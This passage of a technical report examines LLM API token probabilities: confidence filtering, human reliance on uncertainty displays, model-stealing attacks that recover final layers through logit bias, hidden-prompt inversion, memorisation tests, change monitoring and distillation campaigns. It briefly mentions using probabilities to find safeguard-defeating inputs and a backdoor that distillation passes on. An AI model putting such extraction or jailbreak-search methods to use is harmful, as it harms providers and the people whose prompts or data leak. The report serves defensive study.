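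OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 91.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition with single attempts and 97.0% when 512 attempts voted on each answer. When only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings voted, it scored 99.9%. The competition has 30 problems, so this last gain is slightly less than one problem. The same filter raised a smaller DeepSeek model's score from 82.3% to 87.4%, but it lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on another competition, HMMT 2025, from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's confidence in wrong answers.

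Stopping weak attempts early saved 44% to 85% of the tokens, compared with always completing 512 attempts. Accuracy fell in three of twelve comparisons, by less than one percentage point in each. Some of the saving depends little on token probabilities, because the software also stopped making new attempts once 95% of the weighted vote favoured one answer. A developer could get much of that part of the saving by counting answers.

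DeepConf's score may mostly reflect how long an attempt is. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt 500 mathematics problems 16 times each, then compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Ranking attempts from shortest to longest gave a ROC-AUC of 0.72 on competition problems and 0.64 on school problems, compared with 0.59 and 0.63 for DeepConf's score. Once corrected for length, DeepConf's score was no better than chance. Confidence drifts slowly over thousands of tokens, so a longer attempt has more chances to reach a low point even if nothing is wrong with it.

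Mallappa also found that making fewer attempts worked at least as well as stopping attempts early. On competition problems, with half the full compute, making fewer attempts gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. This result comes from one small model, while DeepConf's reported gains come from larger models on harder problems, where length may matter less. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) ranks attempts by their least probable tokens instead of a sliding average, but uses the ranking to choose which reasoning to evaluate, not to improve the final answer.

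Developers can't use DeepConf on closed reasoning models because it needs token probabilities from their hidden reasoning. A provider could run DeepConf internally and return only the winning answer. Developers can try the length ranking themselves wherever the API reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, as OpenAI's does.

### What people do with a score

The clearest improvement in human decisions comes from a study in which the tool's answers were easy to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3. For one group, the tool highlighted measurements in red if their token probability was 50% or less. Another group also saw green highlights on measurements above 50%. The researchers had switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3 to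 get token probabilities.

On a question where the tool tended to give a wrong measurement, 26% of participants without highlights chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green. The highlights prompted people to search again, and the second search returned correct figures. However, the researchers designed the task so that the wrong measurements usually had low probabilities. A popular misconception with a high probability would have been highlighted in green.

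*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that highlights based on token probabilities did not help programmers correct code written by a model. The thirty programmers took an average of 9.6 minutes with the highlights and 9.3 without, a difference too small to be meaningful. The highlights often marked places where the model had several acceptable options, such as variable names, and missed actual mistakes.

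The programmers finished faster, in 8.6 minutes, when the highlights marked code that people were likely to edit. Vasconcelos and colleagues made these highlights by watching other programmers correct the same code, so the highlights were close to an answer key. The experiment shows that pointing to likely errors helps, but not whether a general tool could find them.

Token highlights can also increase reliance on the model. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical training eight difficult medical questions and an answer from GPT-4o mini to each. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by token probability:

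| Display | Agreement with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but people agreed with the model significantly more often when words were shaded. This increase did not depend significantly on whether the model was right. Perhaps people took unshaded words as confirmed. When people saw scores for each step, the share of questions on which they opened a linked source fell from 56% to 32%, and they searched the web less often too. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking, even though the scores were only the model's own estimates.

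Other experiments changed trust without changing the quality of decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers designed the task so that people could do about as well as the model, and they checked that its confidence scores were calibrated. Showing the scores helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but this was not enough to improve the decisions they made with its help. A low score is useful only if the person can do better than the model on that case. If both are right 60% of the time when the model is unsure, using the person's answer instead of the model's doesn't improve accuracy.

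Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found the same limit with language models. The 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Confidence scores calculated from token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates from the model's ordinary explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

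When a model's wording matched its internal confidence score, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for low scores, people were better at judging whether its answers were correct. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this from cases where the wording happened to match. But people did not answer multiple-choice questions more accurately, because most lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

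The way a product presents uncertainty also affects how people respond to it. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. When uncertainty is given as a number, people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard formula for this effect, under which people treat a stated 90% as about 79%.

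In tests with forecasts of rain and loan repayment, calibrating the model was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with its predictions. Adjusting the displayed numbers to offset the way people distort probabilities brought decisions closer to the predictions, but people did not report more trust. Decisions that match predictions more closely aren't necessarily better, and the adjusted numbers are no longer calibrated. A developer trying this would need the original score from the provider so that the product could still use it for thresholds.

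### Evidence from medicine

Recent medical studies support the same caution. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists in predicting a serious complication of bleeding around the brain. The model less often assigned a low risk to patients who later developed the complication. But it also assigned a low risk less often to patients who stayed well, and it was no better than the specialists at telling the two groups apart. The specialists could have achieved a similar effect by lowering their own threshold for concern.

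In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study, trainee general practitioners in Germany said a model could give them a false sense of security when it agreed with their diagnosis. The study can't show how often this leads to mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about health information from language models and measured how sure people were about when to rely on the models. It acknowledges that this measure does not show whether people relied on them appropriately.

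### Why a good threshold can stop working

A threshold can fail because customers start asking harder questions, even if the score ranks answers as well as before. Suppose the threshold accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Share of all answers that are right | Accepted out of 1,000 | Wrong among those accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 580 | 20 | 96.6% |
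| 50% | 400 | 50 | 87.5% |

At $100 per error, the average cost of accepting an answer rises from about $3.40 to $12.50, while a review still costs $4. The share of answers accepted also falls from 58% to 40%, so a developer who tracks it can notice the change before anyone grades an answer.

If a model update assigns higher probabilities to everything, more answers will pass the old threshold, including wrong ones. Developers can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, and by rerunning the same graded questions after each change. Zhang and colleagues note that users who have learned when to trust a model may also accept or reject its advice at the wrong times after an update, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

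Agents need much stricter thresholds because they take many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 96% chance of being right, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, the agent succeeds only 44% of the time. To succeed 96% of the time, it needs each step to have about a 99.8% chance of being right. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time, and few scores could reliably distinguish 99% from 99.8%.

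Reviewing every doubtful step is also impractical. If the software has an independent 10% chance of flagging each step, 88% of 20-step tasks will stop for a person at least once. Agents can correct some of their own mistakes, so these figures may be too pessimistic. A developer could also apply the threshold only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment, and set $E$ to the cost of that action. The score would have to cover the earlier steps as well as the payment itself.

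### The missing field trial

The most important evidence still missing is a field trial that compares the same product with and without scores from the provider. The experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues comes closest, because everyone used the same search tool and only the highlights differed. But the participants were paid to complete three set tasks with a now-obsolete model, and the researchers had arranged for the errors to have low probabilities. The experiment can't show how many errors would reach a real product's customers, or whether people would still notice the highlights after a month.

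A company could run such a trial by randomly assigning requests to two groups and spending the same amount on review in each. One group would use the provider's score to choose which answers to review. The other should use the best score the company can build from text alone, because that is the realistic alternative. The company would need about 6,700 graded answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Companies could do this now with models that still return logprobs, but for other models the provider would have to supply the scores first.

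## What do token probabilities reveal about the model itself?

Token probabilities can reveal the numerical precision of a closed model's logits. If the API also accepts logit bias, they can reveal the model's width (the number of entries in its hidden state) and a scrambled version of its final layer that outsiders cannot unscramble. The other layers stay hidden. Outsiders can also use probabilities to reconstruct secret prompts, look for memorised training data and check whether a provider has quietly changed a model, so people other than competitors also gain from the leak.

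### Why logits give away the width

A model's last step before the softmax is a matrix multiplication,

$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the last hidden state, with $d$ entries, and $W$ is the final layer, which has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than $d$. In this toy model, it has five tokens and $d$ is 2:

| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit for prompt 1, $\mathbf{h}$ = (2, 1) | Logit for prompt 2, $\mathbf{h}$ = (1, 3) | Logit for prompt 3, $\mathbf{h}$ = (3, −1) |
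|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The number of independent columns, called the rank, therefore stops at 2 however many prompts an outsider tries. On a real model the rank stops at $d$, so an outsider can find the model's width by measuring the rank.

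Rounding errors make every column of real data look slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore calculate singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop to estimate the model's width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For five of them, the estimate was within 1 of the true width. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they counted 757 instead of 768 because the model barely used the other 11 directions.

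The first two columns of the table also give the final layer, $W$, multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden states. The outsider doesn't know that matrix and so can't undo the multiplication, which means they can recover the layer only up to a linear transformation. More prompts would not help, since doubling every entry of $W$ and halving every hidden state would leave all the logits unchanged.

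APIs return logprobs instead of logits, but for any one prompt, the two differ by the same constant for every token. Subtracting the average from each column removes this constant, so the argument still holds.

### Extracting the final layer of a commercial model

OpenAI's API returned at most five logprobs per position at the time, so Carlini and colleagues first had to assemble full sets of logits. They added a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushed those tokens into the top five alongside a reference token $R$. If $y$ stands for a returned logprob, then

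$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Suppose token $i$ is given a bias of 20 and its logprob comes back 15 higher than the reference token's. Its true logit is then 5 lower than the reference token's. Each request yields four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the model's width $d$ takes fewer requests, because the logits of slightly more than $d$ tokens are enough.

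OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were correct:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chat version | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

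The team extracted the final layers of Ada and Babbage for less than $20 in total and did not try to extract those of the other three models. At OpenAI's request, they kept the widths of the GPT-3.5 models secret.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only raise the measured width. Open models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, which suggests a similar size for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although some designs have many more parameters than they use for any one token.

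A competitor who obtained the final layer would still lack almost all of the model. In LLaMA 65B, one of the open models Carlini and colleagues tested, the final layer has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 0.4% of the parameters. The earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, so the method's reasoning doesn't hold for them, and the team say in their summary of the work that it probably can't recover a second layer. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer.

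Even removing the scrambling is expensive. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the final layer, so the possible hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid would reveal how the final layer stretches and rotates its input. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the queries needed would cost about $1,000 for Babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipsoid for the 70-billion-parameter model would then take thousands of years of computing.

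### What the providers closed and what they left open

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google and then OpenAI restricted the combined use of logprobs and logit bias before the team published in March 2024. This explains the unannounced change OpenAI's forum users noticed that month. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

The restriction meant that extraction took more requests, but did not prevent it. An outsider who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until it becomes the chosen token. The smallest bias that achieves this equals the difference between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could see logprobs.

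In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered information about the absolute size of a model's logits, which even a complete list of probabilities hides because adding 10 to every logit changes no probability. When a bias is added to a logit, the computer rounds the sum to a nearby number that it can store, and the gaps between storable numbers are wider for larger numbers. With a carefully chosen bias, which token wins can therefore depend on the absolute size of the logits. From token choices alone, Chen and Gong recovered the whole final layer of a small model, up to a linear transformation. They used open models and assumed that the same request always produces the same logits, which commercial APIs don't guarantee.

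Subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias would stop the leak that Chen and Gong found, but not the older search for differences between logits. Removing logit bias would stop both, but developers would lose a useful control. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. A top-20 list alone is far from enough to recover them, because each new prompt brings $d$ unknown numbers, typically thousands, and the list supplies only 20 values. The list also omits part of the distribution. In a small model trained for mathematics, the 20 most probable tokens held about 82% of the probability on average (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*).

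The risk that customers will extract the model's final layer is therefore a good reason not to let them combine logprobs with logit bias, but a weak reason to withhold logprobs altogether.

### Numerical precision from 20 logprobs

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the precision at which a model stores its logits, without using logit bias. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format with only 65,536 possible values. Softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the logprobs no longer look like BF16 values, but adding the constant back recovers them. In one of the paper's examples, three of the logprobs are −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594, which are all BF16 values to within rounding. If a single constant does this for all 20 logprobs, it is extremely unlikely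 to be a coincidence.

The method indicated that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Zhang and colleagues could not check these results with the companies, and other parts of the models may use other formats. They consider the leak minor, and a provider could prevent it by adding a little random noise to the logprobs. The method does not work on Cohere's API, which returns a logprob only for the generated token.

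### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Many products put secret instructions in front of the user's message, and these affect the probability of every token that follows. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a second model can learn to reconstruct a prompt from the first model's next-token probabilities.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using many tokens of the reply. Because of the low rank, they could compress each full set of probabilities to about $d$ numbers without losing information. They then trained a model on 2 million prompts to turn a sequence of these compressed sets back into the original prompt. These are the shares of prompts that it recovered word for word:

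| Target model and type of prompt | Best earlier method using probabilities | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, prompts like those in training | 23% | 51% |
| Llama 2 Chat, coding requests | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 2 Chat, conversations from another dataset | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, prompts like those in training | Not tested | 33% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, conversations from another dataset | Not tested | 5% |

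Withholding probabilities would not make prompts safe, because a method that reads only the text of replies recovered 21% of the prompts in the first row and 17% of the coding requests. The new method needs more than $d$ logprobs at every step, so a top-20 list is not enough for an attacker to use it. Nazir and colleagues put the number at about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which an attacker would have to collect using logit bias.

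Developers who call an API already know their own instructions, and their users normally see only text. The danger arises if a developer passes the probabilities to users or the provider adds hidden instructions of its own.

### Finding memorised training data

A model that has memorised a passage gives each token in it a high probability. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that the model will reproduce the passage exactly, given its opening words. If the 50 tokens of a passage have a typical probability of 0.9, the model will reproduce it about once in 190 attempts. At 0.7, it will do so about once in 55 million attempts. Token probabilities reveal this memorisation immediately, whereas someone who only samples replies would almost certainly miss it.

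*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies the same calculation to books, with one pass through the model per passage. The calculation is harder to do with a closed model, because the API has to return probabilities for text the customer supplies. OpenAI's older API returned them until 2023, when the company stopped customers from combining logprobs with the option that repeated the prompt in the response.

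Someone whose address is in the training data may be harmed if a stranger can use token probabilities to confirm it, whereas an author may want to use them as evidence that a company trained on a particular book. A high probability isn't proof in either case, since a model can also assign high probabilities to clichés and widely quoted passages.

### Detecting silent changes

Customers can use the same sensitivity to check whether the model they are buying has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the top logprobs. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average each token's logprob over many requests and compare the averages from two periods. They then randomly reassign the requests to the two periods to see how often chance alone produces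 as large a difference.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, and it could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. These figures compare it with two alternatives, at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | ROC-AUC for telling altered models from originals | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Repeating an algebra test | 0.88 | $332 |
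| Comparing samples of text | 0.67 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage is lower cost. A check this cheap could give developers who rely on a confidence threshold early warning that they need to grade a new set of answers.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same wherever they run. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

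A change in logprobs doesn't prove that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares logprobs in different serving environments, where new hardware or software can shift them even if the parameters stay the same. A test from Finlayson and colleagues (2024) can help narrow down the cause. If the logits change but are still combinations of the old final layer's columns, that layer is probably the same, and the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the logits no longer fit those columns, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. The test needs full sets of logits, so the restrictions that protect providers from extraction also make it harder for auditors to run. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits to customers outweighed the harm to providers.

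Monitoring also depends on the provider's cooperation. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, returned logprobs. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and return stored values, although customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere.

### What one score per answer would still leak

Token probabilities can also help people search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, because they give more detailed feedback than text does. For the other harms, replacing token-level values with one score per answer would help some victims more than others:

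| Who could be harmed | Leak from token-level values | Leak from one score per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Precision of the logits, and the width and final layer if customers can use logit bias | Very little, unless the score is an exact token probability that responds to logit bias |
| Developer or provider with a secret prompt | The prompt, if an attacker can collect thousands of logprobs per token | Probably little more than the text already reveals |
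| People in the training data | Whether the model has memorised a passage | The same, if the score is the total probability of the text |

The exception in the first row matters because a score for a one-token answer may be that token's probability. Carlini and colleagues showed that a single logprob per request is enough to extract logits if logit bias affects that logprob. They lowered one token's logit by 1 and measured how much the most probable token gained. If the most probable token rises from 0.9000 to 0.9006, the token with the lowered logit had a probability of about 0.001. Rounding the score to two decimals would hide this change, as would calculating the score before applying the bias.

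The memorisation test in the third row needs only a single total. A provider could limit this leak by scoring only text the model has generated, but a customer could still get the model to continue a passage and look at the score. An average would leak nearly as much, since anyone can count the tokens and multiply to get the total.

A probe's score would avoid most of these problems because it doesn't give a separate value for each token in the vocabulary. None of these studies tests how much a probe's scores would reveal over many requests.

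Rounding the scores would also make it harder for customers to detect unannounced changes to a model. They could still track the score for a fixed prompt, but rounding would probably hide a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

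## Does withholding probabilities prevent copying by distillation?

Withholding token probabilities doesn't prevent distillation, because a competitor can train on the text alone. It probably makes copying less efficient, but published experiments don't show how much difference it makes to withhold the short lists of logprobs that commercial APIs return. Anthropic has reported campaigns to copy Claude that involved millions of exchanges, although Claude has never returned logprobs.

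### What probabilities teach that text does not

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. If the copier can see the teacher's full distribution at each position, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \sum_t \sum_v q_t(v)\,\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $q_t(v)$ is the probability the teacher gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $p_t(v)$ is the student's. The loss is zero when the two distributions match everywhere. If the copier has only text, the loss is

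$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \ln p_t(y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the token the teacher wrote. This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the first loss reduces to the second when a single sampled token replaces the distribution.

Each training step raises or lowers the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's own probability. In this invented example, the teacher has written "big":

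| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from full distribution | Push from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| large | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| huge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| all others | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The text pushes the student away from "large", although the teacher gives it a probability of 0.30. If the teacher continued the same passage many times, "large" would appear in 30% of the samples, and the average push would be +0.10, the same as from the full distribution. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that training on samples and training on the full distribution have the same target on average. Probabilities therefore mainly save the copier from collecting many samples. Estimating the 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,100 samples.

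Access to the teacher's probabilities helps most where the teacher is uncertain. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pre-training helped most on tokens that were hard to predict. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.999, the loss is almost the same whether the student trains on the teacher's probabilities or on its text. Some reasoning models give their final decision a probability above 0.99 in nearly every reply, so logprobs for those decisions would add very little information to the text.

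### How much the student gains

Wang and colleagues compared students trained on the teacher's text, on its full distributions, and on both. These are average benchmark scores:

| Teacher and student | Text | Full distribution | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B parameters | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
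| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

A copier who gets logprobs also gets the text, so the relevant comparison is between the last column and text alone. The gain is about 10 points for Llama and about 3 for the others. Part of this gain comes from an extra term in the loss. Without that term, a plain weighted sum of the two losses gained 7.8 points over text alone for Llama and 1.1 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student.

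These students saw probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which no commercial API returns. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi et al., 2025) tested shorter lists by training models with 300 million parameters on web text, with and without a teacher's probabilities. A student given probabilities for only the teacher's 25 most probable tokens predicted text slightly worse than one trained without a teacher. The loss treated every unlisted token as impossible, which made the student overconfident in the listed ones. When the missing probability went to the token that actually came next, a list of 20 tokens achieved 73% of the improvement from full distributions, and a list of 100 achieved 97%.

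A limit of 20 alternatives is therefore weak protection against a copier who handles the missing probability sensibly. But the comparison was with human text, not text from the teacher, so the 73% doesn't measure how much logprobs add to a model's replies. A copier also couldn't repeat the experiment through an API that returns logprobs only for text the model generated.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, report that published distillation work uses lists of 10 to 128 tokens per position, and that studies disagree about whether shortening the list does harm. They prove that if the copier rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1, the loss doesn't depend on how much probability the student puts on unlisted tokens. In one of their examples, that share rises from 0.20 to 0.60 without changing the loss. In their main training runs, though,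 this had a smaller effect than changing the teacher and student.

Two studies directly compared distillation from text with distillation from logits, but they tested planted behaviours rather than useful skills. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) implanted a backdoor in the teacher and found that distillation from text alone had 77% of the effect of distillation with logits in a Qwen test and 49% in a Llama test. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found that using the top 128 logits instead of text raised the rate of biased responses by at most 4.2% across the settings tested.

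Nie and colleagues measured a skill. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer the improvement to a copy of the original model:

| What the student learned from | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|
| Top-k probabilities on the questions | 12% |
| Full distributions on the questions | 56% |
| Worked solutions written by the teacher | 96% |

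The result shows that worked solutions can transfer nearly all of the skill without any probabilities. The first two students saw the teacher's probabilities only for the text of the questions, so logprobs might still be useful alongside worked solutions.

The missing experiment is to train student models on different amounts of a teacher model's text, with and without the top 20 logprobs. It would show how much extra text makes up for the lack of probabilities, which a provider needs to know to judge how much withholding them raises a copier's costs.

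### The campaigns of 2026

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewriting politically sensitive answers |
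| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had to work from Claude's text. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

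The same month, *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, described common copying methods. Copiers extract a model's reasoning, ask it to critique reasoning they supply, have it explain how it grades answers, collect its replies as training data, or train a student model until its replies are indistinguishable from the teacher's. None of these methods uses logprobs. The brief mentions access to a teacher's probability distribution only when it discusses authorised distillation, such as a company making a smaller version of its own model.

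Later reports describe larger campaigns. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news summary, puts a campaign by Alibaba alone at 151 million exchanges. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distillation. The targets they list include GPT-4o, which returned logprobs, as well as GPT-5 and several versions of Claude, which did not.

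The Claude campaigns show that competitors consider text alone worth collecting on a huge scale, but not whether those competitors would have used logprobs if Claude had returned them.

### Which output defences work

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested whether providers can protect a model by changing the text it returns. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned from 10,000 of the teacher's replies. Jiang tried nine defences: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and removing the working so that only the final answer remained. These are the strongest versions of each:

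| Defence | Student on competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Student on Python programming (HumanEval+) | Teacher's own replies on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72% |
| 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Replies cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 13% |

Only removing the working had a large effect, and only on mathematics. The student trained on those replies ended up worse at mathematics than before distillation, which Jiang attributes to learning to skip the steps. But it may have done badly partly because its training data were poor. The share of replies graded correct fell from 78% to 13% (last column), although deleting the working after the teacher has finished shouldn't change its final answer. The deletion probably also damaged or lost many answers.

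The test covers one teacher and one student from the same model family, and a naive copier who asked each question once and trained on every answer. Jiang notes that copying between different families may be harder, but that a more careful copier would probably get around the defences more easily. The experiment didn't include logprobs, so it can't show whether withholding them works, but it does show that useful text is hard to protect, because the qualities that make it useful to customers also make it useful for training.

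### The case for making copying harder

Withholding logprobs can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop copying. If a competitor needed twice as much text without them, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would grow to 32 million, which would cost more and give the provider more traffic to detect. Delaying the competitor by a few months could also matter commercially if the provider releases a better model in the meantime.

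In its 2025 list of risks for language model applications, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises operators to restrict or obscure logprobs and logit bias. The advice is a general precaution against model theft, and OWASP doesn't estimate how much protection it provides. Logit bias does more than logprobs to expose a model's parameters, and providers can restrict it separately.

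The US government has also addressed copying, in a White House memorandum (NSTM-4) in April 2026 and in the agencies' advisory in September. The advisory recommends detecting suspicious accounts, subtly altering responses to suspected copiers, and sharing intelligence between companies. These measures target suspected copiers, whereas withholding logprobs affects every customer.

Targeted measures against distillation may already be working. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), these safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Claude returned no logprobs before or after the change, so the reduction must have come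 from measures other than withholding them.

The amount of data collected only indirectly measures what copiers gain. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that defences can look effective immediately after distillation but fail once the copier trains the student further. In one test, after this extra training, students that had learned from mildly degraded text almost caught up with one that had learned from normal text. Further training might also make up for missing logprobs, but the study didn't test this.

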